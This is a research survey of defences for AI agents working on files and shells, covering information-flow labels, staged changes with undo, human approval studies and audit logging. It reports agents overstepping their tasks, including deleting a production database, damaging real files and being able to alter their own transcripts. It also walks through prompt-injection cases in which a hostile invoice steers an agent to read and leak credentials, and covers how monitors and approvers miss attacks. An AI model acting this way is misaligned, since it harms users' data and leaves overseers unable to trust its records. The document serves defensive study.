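Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar or comparing published papers with a private project. From the 11 that involved untrusted data they built 19 attack tasks. They also used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. An agent based on GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times under each of five defences:

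- The lax sandbox allowed everything.
- The standard sandbox imitated Claude Code's restrictions.
- The strict sandbox blocked all file changes and most network access.
- "Naive IFC" gave every shell result the label untrusted and confidential, without observing what the command had read.
- Flowsh was the fifth.

In the first setting, each defence asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe, and an ideal approver rejected exactly the actions that an attack had influenced:

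| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96% | 6.7 | 78% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 64% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Naive IFC | 61% | 1.8 | 68% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.4 |

No attack succeeded in this setting under any defence because the approver was assumed to be perfect, so the number of questions is more informative. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the hostile text reached the model, Flowsh's first question was about the attack itself, so a user would not have had to answer harmless questions first. Whether real users would then answer correctly is untested.

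The second setting had no approver. The sandboxes allowed whatever their rules permitted, and the two IFC systems blocked anything they could not guarantee:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 8% | 65% |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0% | 2% |
| Naive IFC | 35% | 0% | 21% |
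| Flowsh | 59% | 0% | 62% |

The attacks in both settings assumed the worst case, in which hostile text takes complete control of the model's output as soon as the model reads it, so Flowsh's result of zero doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. The difference between Flowsh and naive IFC on Terminal-Bench shows how much Flowsh gains from observing a command's actual inputs.

Without an approver, Flowsh does worst on tasks like Ana's, which combine untrusted data with confidential data. The agent completed 6 of 27 runs of such tasks, but all 18 runs that needed only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. With the ideal approver, it completed 21 of the 27.

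The researchers designed the tasks, attacks and policy themselves and labelled each task's files by hand, so the results show how Flowsh performs with accurate labels. All eight attacks that tried to leak data used the network, and none used a shared folder. Flowsh also ends every process when a command finishes. This caused 21 of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver, because those tasks needed a server or another program to keep running.

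A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds in Flowsh and 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer in Flowsh.

### Labels in kernel tables

Labels do not have to be stored with the files. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, present Argus, which keeps two tables in the Linux kernel, one of tainted processes and one of tainted files. An administrator supplies a list of sensitive paths, such as the folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. The taint then spreads as follows:

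- A process becomes tainted when it opens a sensitive or tainted file for reading.
- A file becomes tainted when a tainted process opens it for writing.
- A new process inherits the taint of its parent.
- Pipes and local sockets pass the taint between processes.

A command returns its output to the agent through a pipe, so one command that reads Ana's credentials taints the agent and everything the agent starts afterwards. If the model later copies the key from its context into another command, that command is tainted too.

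A tainted process may send data without review only to destinations that Argus has derived from the user's request. If it tries to contact any other address, even one that an administrator has approved for general use, Argus suspends the process and a separate language model judges whether the transfer fits the task. If the model decides it does not, Argus ends only the command that attempted the transfer and its child processes, and the agent can try another way.

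Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios with four models, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs. Argus reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 39% for GPT-5.1 and from 8% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The share of user tasks completed fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. But with GLM-5.2, Argus raised a false alarm in 28% of harmless runs. Attacks hidden in local files, which are the closest to Ana's case, still succeeded in 53% to 80% of scenarios for three of the four models.

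These figures are for Argus as a whole, including the permissions it derives from the request and the second model's judgements, so they don't show how much the taint tracking contributes. Argus would also have trouble stopping Ana's leak, because its limit on tainted processes applies to network transfers and her request authorises the write to the summary. The second model would review the read of the credentials file only after it had happened.

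### Labels in the agent's runtime

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps labels in the runtime, the software layer between the model and its tools. Each piece of data has labels for sensitivity, trust, integrity and ownership, and references to the exact versions of its sources. An administrator's registry lists recipients and the most sensitive data each may receive. Unlisted recipients may receive only data of normal sensitivity, and the model cannot declare a recipient trustworthy.

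The registry also covers the model provider. In Roy's case, Flowsh would label the compiler's output as confidential but still return it to the agent, whereas a runtime that treats the provider as a recipient can stop the text before it reaches the model.

In Zhang's scripted tests, which covered 33 tasks and 119 effects, Agent libOS permitted none of the forbidden effects and refused none of the allowed ones. Another 12 runs with a real model also stayed within the rules. The scripted tests show that the runtime enforces its rules on the operations it handles, but a program that the agent is allowed to start can bypass those operations and act directly on the computer with the user's rights.

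| | Flowsh | Argus | Agent libOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the labels are | In each file's extended attributes | In kernel tables | In the runtime's records |
| What they track | Trust and permitted readers | Contact with sensitive files | Sensitivity, trust, integrity and ownership |
| How long they last | As long as the file keeps them | One session | As long as the runtime keeps the records |
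| Do they cover files that a script opens? | Yes | Yes | Only through the runtime's own operations |

ActPlane also keeps its labels in kernel tables, and Kim and colleagues point out that its paper does not describe how the labels would persist between sessions.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Because a join can only make a label more restrictive, labels accumulate. Once Ana's agent has read an invoice, everything it writes is labelled untrusted. If she then asks it in the same conversation to correct a git hook, Flowsh will ask for approval, even though the hook is unrelated to the invoices. The resulting file passes its label to whatever reads it next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end state "label explosion", in which every label covers everything and labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

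One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In the dual-LLM pattern, a second model without tools reads the invoice and puts the total in a labelled variable. The first model can direct a program to add up the variables without seeing their contents, so its context stays trusted. Flowsh still applies the variables' label to any command that uses them, so the summary is untrusted, but the later work on the hook remains trusted.

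The pattern works less well when the next step depends on the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes how two systems handle this. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on results that arrive during the task. In FIDES, the agent may look inside a variable, but doing so taints its context and restricts what it can do afterwards.

Dividing the work among several agents also slows the spread of sensitive labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents in which some tool calls introduced a sensitive label and nothing could remove it. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, which was lowest when agents could communicate directly. With five agents and a task in which 4 of 20 calls introduced the label, the share was about five percentage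 points higher when everything had to go through a central coordinator than with direct links.

Adding agents reduced the share too, but in well-connected teams the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. Even the ideal arrangement of links left many calls under a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. The simulation used randomly generated tasks and no language model, so its percentages don't predict the loss in a real team.

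A more precise solution would measure how much each input influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to do this: replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information the output carries, remove or alter an input and see whether the action changes, or trace the influence inside the model. All three remain research problems. An estimate that is sometimes wrong would weaken the guarantee, because an attacker could look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

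### Who sets the first label

Every calculation starts from labels that somebody has chosen. Flowsh gives unlabelled files a configurable default label, which in the tests was untrusted and readable only by the user. This default suits the invoices, which arrive from outside, and keeps the credentials confidential. But it makes Ana's own notes untrusted, so an agent that reads them will ask more questions than necessary. Ana or an administrator can avoid this by labelling whole folders as trusted.

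Argus has the opposite weakness, because reading a file that isn't on its list of sensitive paths causes no taint. At PocketOS, the token that deleted the production database was in a file unrelated to the task, and a list of the usual credential folders might well have missed it. Under Flowsh's default, reading that file would have labelled the command untrusted and confidential, and the request to the hosting provider would have needed approval. But reading any other unlabelled file would have had the same effect, so the person asked for approval might not have noticed anything unusual.

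Labels for online sources are even coarser. Flowsh assigns one label to each server, although a site such as GitHub holds text from millions of people. In its tests, package repositories counted as trusted, although anyone can publish to many of them. If an agent in a trusted context installed a malicious package, the package's code would run with a trusted label, and the either-or rule would let it send out confidential files.

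### Archives, git and shared drives

Extended attributes survive only if the software that moves a file preserves them. Git records a file's contents, its name and whether it is executable, but not its extended attributes. The archive program tar leaves them out unless the user asks to include them. A network share keeps them only if the server and the protocol support them, so the label on Ana's summary may not survive on the team's drive. Like SELinux labels, they can also be lost when an editor saves by replacing the file.

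Data keeps its label restrictions when it is archived and unpacked inside Flowsh. The command that creates the archive reads all the files, so the archive gets the join of their labels, and everything that a later command unpacks from it inherits that join. Flowsh also discards any labels that a command tries to write, so a supplier cannot get files treated as trusted by labeling them that way in an archive.

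A label that covers a whole file can be imprecise. If Ana archived a public price list together with her credentials, an agent that unpacked the archive would get a price list labeled as readable only by Ana. Git can cause the same problem on a larger scale because it packs the contents of many files into one. One confidential file in a pack could cause everything the agent later checks out from that pack to be labeled confidential.

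When a label is lost outside Flowsh, for example because Ana unpacks an archive by hand, the default label applies the next time an agent reads the files. A strict default then causes unnecessary questions, and a lenient one can cause a leak. On a colleague's computer without Flowsh, nothing checks the labels. Agent libOS addresses part of this problem by treating a git push as a transfer to a particular recipient and checking the labels before the push starts, but it can't control the data once the remote server has it.

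### Letting some data out

Work sometimes requires an exception to the restrictions set by labels. Declassification permits the release of particular confidential data, and endorsement allows particular untrusted data to be treated as trusted for a stated purpose. If Ana wants to send the summary to the firm's outside accountant, who is not a permitted reader, somebody has to declassify it first.

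In Flowsh, the blocked request produces an approval number, which the agent submits with its next command. If Ana agrees, that command may send data with that label to that server. The approval lasts only for that command, but it doesn't specify the content, so the command could send other data with the same label.

Agent libOS ties each release to one process, one recipient, the exact content, the versions of its sources and a deadline, and each release works only once. If the agent changed the summary after Ana approved it, the release would no longer match. The data keeps its label, so the next transfer needs a new decision. Permanently lowering a label requires a separate right, which the model's standard tools cannot request.

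These restrictions would achieve little if the agent could bypass them with a persuasive explanation. In *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks labels across teams of agents, a model may cite evidence in its explanation, but only an explicit release rule can remove a label.

Under the either-or rule, an agent with a trusted context may send confidential data anywhere without asking. Ana therefore doesn't have to approve an upload she requests before the agent has read any invoices, but a confidential file that the agent sends by mistake also goes through. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove the exception for trusted contexts, which would require more approvals in ordinary work.

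Endorsement is harder to automate. Suppose the firm's payment program accepts only trusted figures. Ana's summary is untrusted because it derives from the invoices, and in Agent libOS, permission to release data cannot override a minimum level of integrity. Someone would have to check the figures against the invoices before endorsing them. A digital signature could confirm which supplier sent an invoice, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that proving where data came from does not prove it is safe. An invoice with a valid signature can still contain the line about Ana's credentials.

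## Holding changes back: staging, undo and approval

Flowsh stages a forbidden file change, which means it keeps the change apart from the real files until Ana decides on it. It never sends a forbidden network request. Kim and colleagues made this distinction because Flowsh can discard a command's file changes afterwards but can't take back data it has sent to a remote server.

### What Ana can take back

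Ana can reverse a write, a rename or a deletion as long as the old contents still exist and nobody has acted on the new ones. Staging meets both conditions because the original file stays where it was and only the agent's own commands can read the new version. Ana can therefore decide whether to keep the changes after a command has run, when she knows its effects.

Undo doesn't work once a secret has been read or a message has left the machine. After the agent has opened Ana's SSH key and passed the text to the model, nothing she does on her laptop makes the key secret again. Any control over these effects has to act beforehand, when less information is available.

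Some effects are reversible only at first. A summary that contains Ana's cloud credentials does no harm while it is staged, but it discloses them once it reaches the team's folder. An outside service can also change which actions are reversible, as PocketOS's hosting provider did when it made deletions reversible for 48 hours.

### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS, the Linux file system that Zhong and colleagues built, sits on top of the computer's ordinary file system, called the base. A companion program runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as its root directory, so every file that the command or its scripts open goes through YoloFS. It keeps three structures:

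- The **flat file store** is a directory that holds the contents of new and changed files under numbers instead of names.
- The **override tree**, in the kernel's memory, maps a path to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the base, or to "absent". A path without an entry leads to the base as usual.
- The **session journal** is a file to which the kernel appends a record whenever the override tree changes.

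If a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store and directs the writes to the copy. A deletion only marks the path as absent. A rename changes the tree without copying the file, so large files take no longer to rename than small ones.

Suppose Ana has a folder called `reports` with the files `draft.txt`, `final.txt` and `notes.txt`, and her agent rewrites the draft, makes it the final version and archives the folder. The steps follow an example from Zhong and colleagues, with different names:

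| Operation | Journal record | Change to the override tree |
|---|---|---|
| Open `draft.txt` for writing and empty it | Stage | `draft.txt` → stored file 1 |
| Write the new text | None | None, because the text goes into file 1 |
| Delete `final.txt` | Delete | `final.txt` → absent |
| Rename `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | Rename | `final.txt` → stored file 1, `draft.txt` → absent |
| Create the folder `archive` | Stage | `archive` → stored folder 2 |
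| Move `reports` to `archive/2026` | Rename | `archive/2026` → `reports` in the base, `reports` → absent |

The agent now sees a folder `archive/2026` with the new `final.txt` and the old `notes.txt`. On disk, `reports` still holds all three original files. YoloFS didn't copy `notes.txt` because the entry for `archive/2026` leads to the file in its original location.

At the end of the session, the companion program replays the journal, compares the result with the base and shows Ana the net changes. The folder has moved, `draft.txt` is gone and `final.txt` has new contents. She can commit the changes, discard them or leave them staged, but the agent cannot commit or discard them.

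### Returning to an earlier state

With only one staged state, Ana would have to keep or discard a whole session because of one bad command. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command by default. Each snapshot only adds a marker to the journal and raises a counter. If a later command opens a file that was staged under a lower count, YoloFS copies the file before changing it and keeps the older version in the store.

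Each journal record includes what the path referred to before the change. The companion program can therefore list a command's effects using only that command's journal records, and it shows the list to the agent as soon as the command finishes.

If the list shows a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The companion program works out which stretches of the journal led to that snapshot, replays them and gives the kernel the resulting tree. The abandoned stretch stays in the journal. Suppose one command writes Ana's summary, the next deletes her invoices, and the agent goes back to the snapshot between them. Ana can still find the deletion when she reviews the session, and the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake.

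### Questions when a file is opened

Snapshots don't protect secrets, so YoloFS also checks accesses before they happen. A path can be set to `allow`, `read-only`, `deny`, `ask`, or `write-ask`, which allows reads but asks before writes. A path without its own setting inherits one from the nearest folder above it.

When a command touches a path set to `ask`, the kernel pauses it and shows Ana the path, the operation and the name of the process. She can answer once or turn her answer into a rule, and if she doesn't answer in time, the access fails. The kernel accepts answers and new rules only from outside the agent's processes. Unlike a Landlock restriction, a rule can be loosened while the command is running.

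If the line in the invoice sends Ana's agent to her credentials, YoloFS prompts her for permission to open that file, whichever program is trying to open it. YoloFS controls access to the file but not the network, so a process she allows to read the credentials for an upload could send them anywhere. In the team's tests, files inside the project folder needed no permission, so under those settings an agent could read a token stored there without a prompt.

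### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code checker deleted source files, and an installer overwrote the configuration. In some tasks the agent could have read the damaging script beforehand, while in others the damage came from a compiled program without source code. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and ran three other agents without YoloFS. They didn't tell the agents to look out for damage.

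| Agent | Undid the damage itself | Left the damage staged for the user | Asked the user before running the command | Damaged the real files | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex asked for approval each time because its sandbox had blocked the command. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

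In the three cases that Claude Code didn't correct, the damage looked like part of the task. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. YoloFS kept the real files intact, but a user would still have had to spot the problem before committing, and no users took part. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice there than among the hundreds of changes in a long session.

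The second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of them, compared with 98% without it, and the average number of questions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex completed all the tasks, with an average of 0.4 questions each, although it often had to run a command twice. A program answered every question with "allow", and with "don't ask again" where it could, so the figures count interruptions but don't show whether people would have answered well.

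Staging in YoloFS has little effect on speed. Reading and writing a staged file was within 2% of the speed of ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath. In a longer test, the team built the Linux kernel and repeatedly changed its code. YoloFS again kept up with ext4, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Git, file-system snapshots and OverlayFS

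Many developers already rely on git to undo an agent's changes. It works well for the files it tracks but misses those outside the project and those the user has told it to ignore, which often include large files and secrets. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can damage, as happened to the developer who lost 48,218 files.

The file systems ZFS and Btrfs can save snapshots of whole folders or disks, but these don't separate the agent's changes from Ana's. If she restored a snapshot from before the agent started, she could lose an hour of her own work. ZFS and Btrfs also use their own disk formats, so she would first have to move her files onto one of them.

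OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, is the most similar system to YoloFS. It places a writable layer over a read-only one and stores changes in the writable layer. To rename a file from the read-only layer, it has to copy the whole file into the writable one. A single layer records only the combined result of the changes, so preserving the state after each command requires a stack of layers, which gets slower to search as it grows. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down.

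Flowsh avoids the stack because it uses OverlayFS for one command at a time. Kim and colleagues have the user accept or reject all of a command's changes together because applying only some of them can be worse than applying none. For example, if a command renames a file and updates the settings that refer to it, accepting only the rename leaves the settings referring to a filename that no longer exists.

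Sandlock stages changes without OverlayFS or administrator rights. According to Wang and Zheng, it intercepts the system calls that change files and captures their effects. When the command ends, Sandlock applies the changes, discards them or keeps them for inspection. Users can also preview the changes with a dry run.

### How carefully people approve

With staging, Ana still has to make decisions about secrets during the session and about the changes at the end. Most current agents ask for far more decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a widely quoted figure, that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

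A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 3 in 100 were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic reports better evidence in the same article. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. But the decline within a session fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests.

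Anthropic used these results to argue for auto mode, in which a second model decides in the user's place. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says edits inside the project folder skip this check because the user can review them through version control. A folder like Ana's has no version control, so an overwritten invoice would get neither the check nor the review.

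Developers who check an agent's code closely may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so. The developers reported their own habits, and some quick approvals may have been sensible.

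A quick "always allow" shouldn't count as a considered rule either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. In YoloFS, too, a single answer given out of fatigue can become a lasting rule.

### Why the text of a command is a poor guide

Approval prompts usually give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most products show only a one-line command. Products preview the actual change mainly when the agent edits files through the file tools.

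Ana cannot tell from a command such as `cargo build`, which compiles a software project, that a malicious package in the project will read her SSH key during the build. Refusing one command also does little to protect a file, because many others can delete it.

Approval requests for long commands are also hard to understand. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested permission for a chain of commands with error handling and a search at the end. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let that program edit any file it could access without further approval. A rule attached to the file's path would have been narrower and easier to understand.

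Even an exact description of the next action can mislead if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to Ana's work. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file's name doesn't reveal that it contains the raw rows.

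The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
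| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request in a hundred.

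### Does reviewing changes together help?

Reviewing staged changes should help Ana decide well, because she makes one decision instead of dozens and judges what has happened instead of guessing what a command will do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes in code were less likely to approve risky actions, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without a close look. This is only a correlation, and the researchers leave the hypothesis that previews of effects improve decisions for future studies.

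Asking users fewer questions does not by itself protect them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who approved every action separately. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

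The closest evidence on reviewing finished work is discouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to find errors in an agent's work on the web. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable, which is the same kind of mistake Claude Code made about the deployment script.

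Checking an agent's work at a few points during a task may be better than checking only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people corrected simulated agents on tasks such as shopping and image editing. They finished 13.5% sooner with intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. Most of the time saved came from errors early in a task. When errors came late, the extra checks added a little time. The study did not measure how much harm people caught.

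None of these experiments compared people's decisions when reviewing a batch of staged file changes with their decisions when approving one action at a time. The likely benefit for Ana depends on the kind of damage. If the list of staged changes showed only one new summary, she could see at a glance that her invoices were intact. But to discover that a supplier had made the agent report a false total, she would have to open the summary and add up the invoices herself.

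## Audit: recording who caused each file action

A list of staged changes shows Ana what her agent did, provided she reads it before committing. Suppose she doesn't, and a week later a colleague finds her cloud credentials in the team's summary. Ana owns the file, but every process on her laptop that could have written it ran under her account, so ownership doesn't show whether Ana, her agent or some other program put the credentials there. Finding out requires records made when the file was written. Audit means keeping such records and checking them against a policy.

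### What one record should contain

A useful record of a file action has eight fields. For the moment when the agent opened Ana's credentials, they would be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Object | The credentials file, by path and inode |
| Operation | Open for reading |
| Outcome | Succeeded |
| User | Ana |
| Agent | The invoice agent, its version and any sub-agent involved |
| Session | The conversation and the tool call within it |
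| Grant relied on | None that covers this file |
| Input that led to the action | One supplier's invoice |

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, requires most of these fields, along with the time and an identifier that connects the records of one request. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the draft requires the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The draft's list also omits the text that led to the action. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, starting with some uses in December 2027, but Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular question.

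A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule π a set of required fields. If one of those fields is absent from every relevant record in a log L, then π(L) = ⊥, which means that nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was broken. Suppose Ana's firm lets agents open credentials only under a grant that names the file. If the log doesn't record grants, nobody can use it to check this rule, however many file operations it lists.

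The grant also needs a reliable source. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent's log records that a user confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues grants has no matching grant. Under the IETF draft, such a confirmation is not authorization by itself. Zhao therefore counts the email as a violation of the firm's policy, provided the server's log is complete. Even a valid grant shows only that somebody approved the action from the user's account, not what that person understood.

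### What an ordinary system log shows

SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* describes the purpose of Linux's audit system as finding out whether anybody violated the security policy, and who did. An administrator chooses which files or system calls it logs. If the credentials file is among them, the agent's access might produce the record below. It follows the format in Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files*, with fewer fields and with names in place of numeric codes:

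```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1796463720.512:8841): syscall=openat success=yes
    ppid=5120 pid=5127 auid=ana uid=ana ses=3
    comm="python3" exe="/usr/bin/python3" key="cloud-credentials"
type=CWD msg=audit(1796463720.512:8841): cwd="/home/ana/invoices"
type=PATH msg=audit(1796463720.512:8841):
    name="/home/ana/.aws/credentials" inode=409312 ouid=ana
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1796463720.512:8841): proctitle="python3 total.py"
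```

All four entries describe one event. They identify the file, the system call, the outcome and the user, and they show that a Python script started in the invoice folder opened the credentials. The record would look much the same if Ana had run the script herself. It doesn't identify the agent, the conversation, the grant or the invoice. The parent process number, 5120, may help trace the event to the harness, but only if another record shows which program had that number at the time.

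The number after `ses` identifies Ana's login session. According to a post signed Steve on the Linux audit mailing list, all processes in a session inherit this number, so her text editor and her agent normally have the same one. According to the same post, `auid` holds the account originally used to log in, even if a process later switches to another account.

If the agent has a separate account, the audit record can identify both the user and the agent, as a delegation token does. For example, if Ana logs in and then starts the agent as `ana-agent`, the record contains `auid=ana uid=ana-agent`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, changing `auid` once it is set requires a special privilege, and an administrator can forbid changes altogether. On a system with SELinux, the record also includes the process's domain, so a domain such as `agent_t` would identify the agent.

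### The transcript, the tool-call log and the kernel

The agent's transcript is the saved conversation, including the user's request, the model's output and the results of tool calls. It is the best source for explaining an action because it contains the text that the model received. But if the agent runs a script, the transcript shows the script's file operations only if the script prints them.

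The agent may also be able to change its own transcript. Li and colleagues tested three products, and two allowed this in bypass mode. The third blocked the attempt by filtering the text of commands, but the file itself had no protection. None of the products checked a saved transcript for changes before resuming a session from it.

These experiments show that agents can alter transcripts, but not that they do so in everyday work. If an attacker has used hostile text to take control of an agent, the transcript may lack the steps an investigator needs, so a clean transcript can't rule out an attack. Transcripts are better evidence of ordinary mistakes, where nothing directs the agent to hide its actions.

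A tool-call log comes from ordinary code in the harness or in a separate gateway. It can include the agent, the arguments and the grant. An entry for Ana's summary, adapted from one of Zhao's samples, might read:

```
{
  "corr": "task-41/call-19",
  "agent": "invoice-agent/2.4",
  "subject": "ana",
  "tool": "create_file",
  "args": { "path": "/team/accounts/summary.txt", "sha256": "9f2c...e1" },
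  "authz": { "grant": "g-5531" },
  "outcome": "created"
}
```

The value after `sha256` is a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. An auditor can use it to check whether the summary on the shared drive is still the version the agent wrote. When a call runs `total.py`, however, the log includes only the command, not which files the script opened.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Logs can also be incomplete without an attack. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a research harness, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

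The kernel can record file operations by any program the agent starts, but someone reading its log also needs the conversation to tell a deletion that Ana requested from a mistaken one. Besides the audit system, Linux has eBPF, which lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to combine kernel events with the messages between an agent and its model. It links a model's reply to later system calls using process ancestry, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds and matching text, such as a filename. In one simulated prompt injection, it reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model correctly identified the attack. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%. The links are still inferences, because a background program started by an earlier command might open a file just after an unrelated reply.

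### How Agent-Warden follows a file to its next reader

A file that an agent wrote can influence other processes after the agent has finished. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this influence by marking the agent's first process and applying four rules in the kernel. Three of them spread the mark, much as Argus spreads taint, to processes that a marked process starts, to files it writes, and to any process that reads a marked file, even one the agent didn't start. The fourth passes a process's mark to its parent when the process ends. Renaming a file doesn't remove its mark.

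The kernel reports each step to a separate program, which builds a graph of the connections. In the main test, the agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another command renamed it. An independent monitoring script on the same machine then started the program `cat`, which read the renamed file. Agent-Warden recovered this chain:

agent → script → temporary file → renamed file → `cat` → write to `monitor.log`

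Langfuse, a tool that traces model calls and tool calls inside an application, recorded the agent's own steps but not those that followed through the file. Langfuse can connect separate programs if they pass along a shared identifier, but the monitoring script did not do this. Agent-Warden recovered the chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two software versions and two types of computer. The team designed the scenario around Agent-Warden's four rules, so the result shows that the rules work reliably but is little evidence of how much of an unplanned incident they would capture.

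On a synthetic workload of process starts and file operations, Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and system CPU time by 0.6% to 3.7%. On the faster computer, the measurements varied by more than the average increase.

If Ana's agent changed a git hook, Agent-Warden could connect her next use of git to that edit. But the marks disappear when the laptop restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory. Agent-Warden also misses some ways of accessing files, such as mapping a file directly into a program's memory. The marks can also spread too far. A backup program that reads one marked file gets the mark, and so does everything it writes afterwards.

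### What a hash chain proves

Nian and colleagues rank logs by their protection against later changes, from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Linux can enforce this on a file, though an agent that can run commands as root could remove the restriction.

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry eᵢ also depends on the previous fingerprint:

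hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

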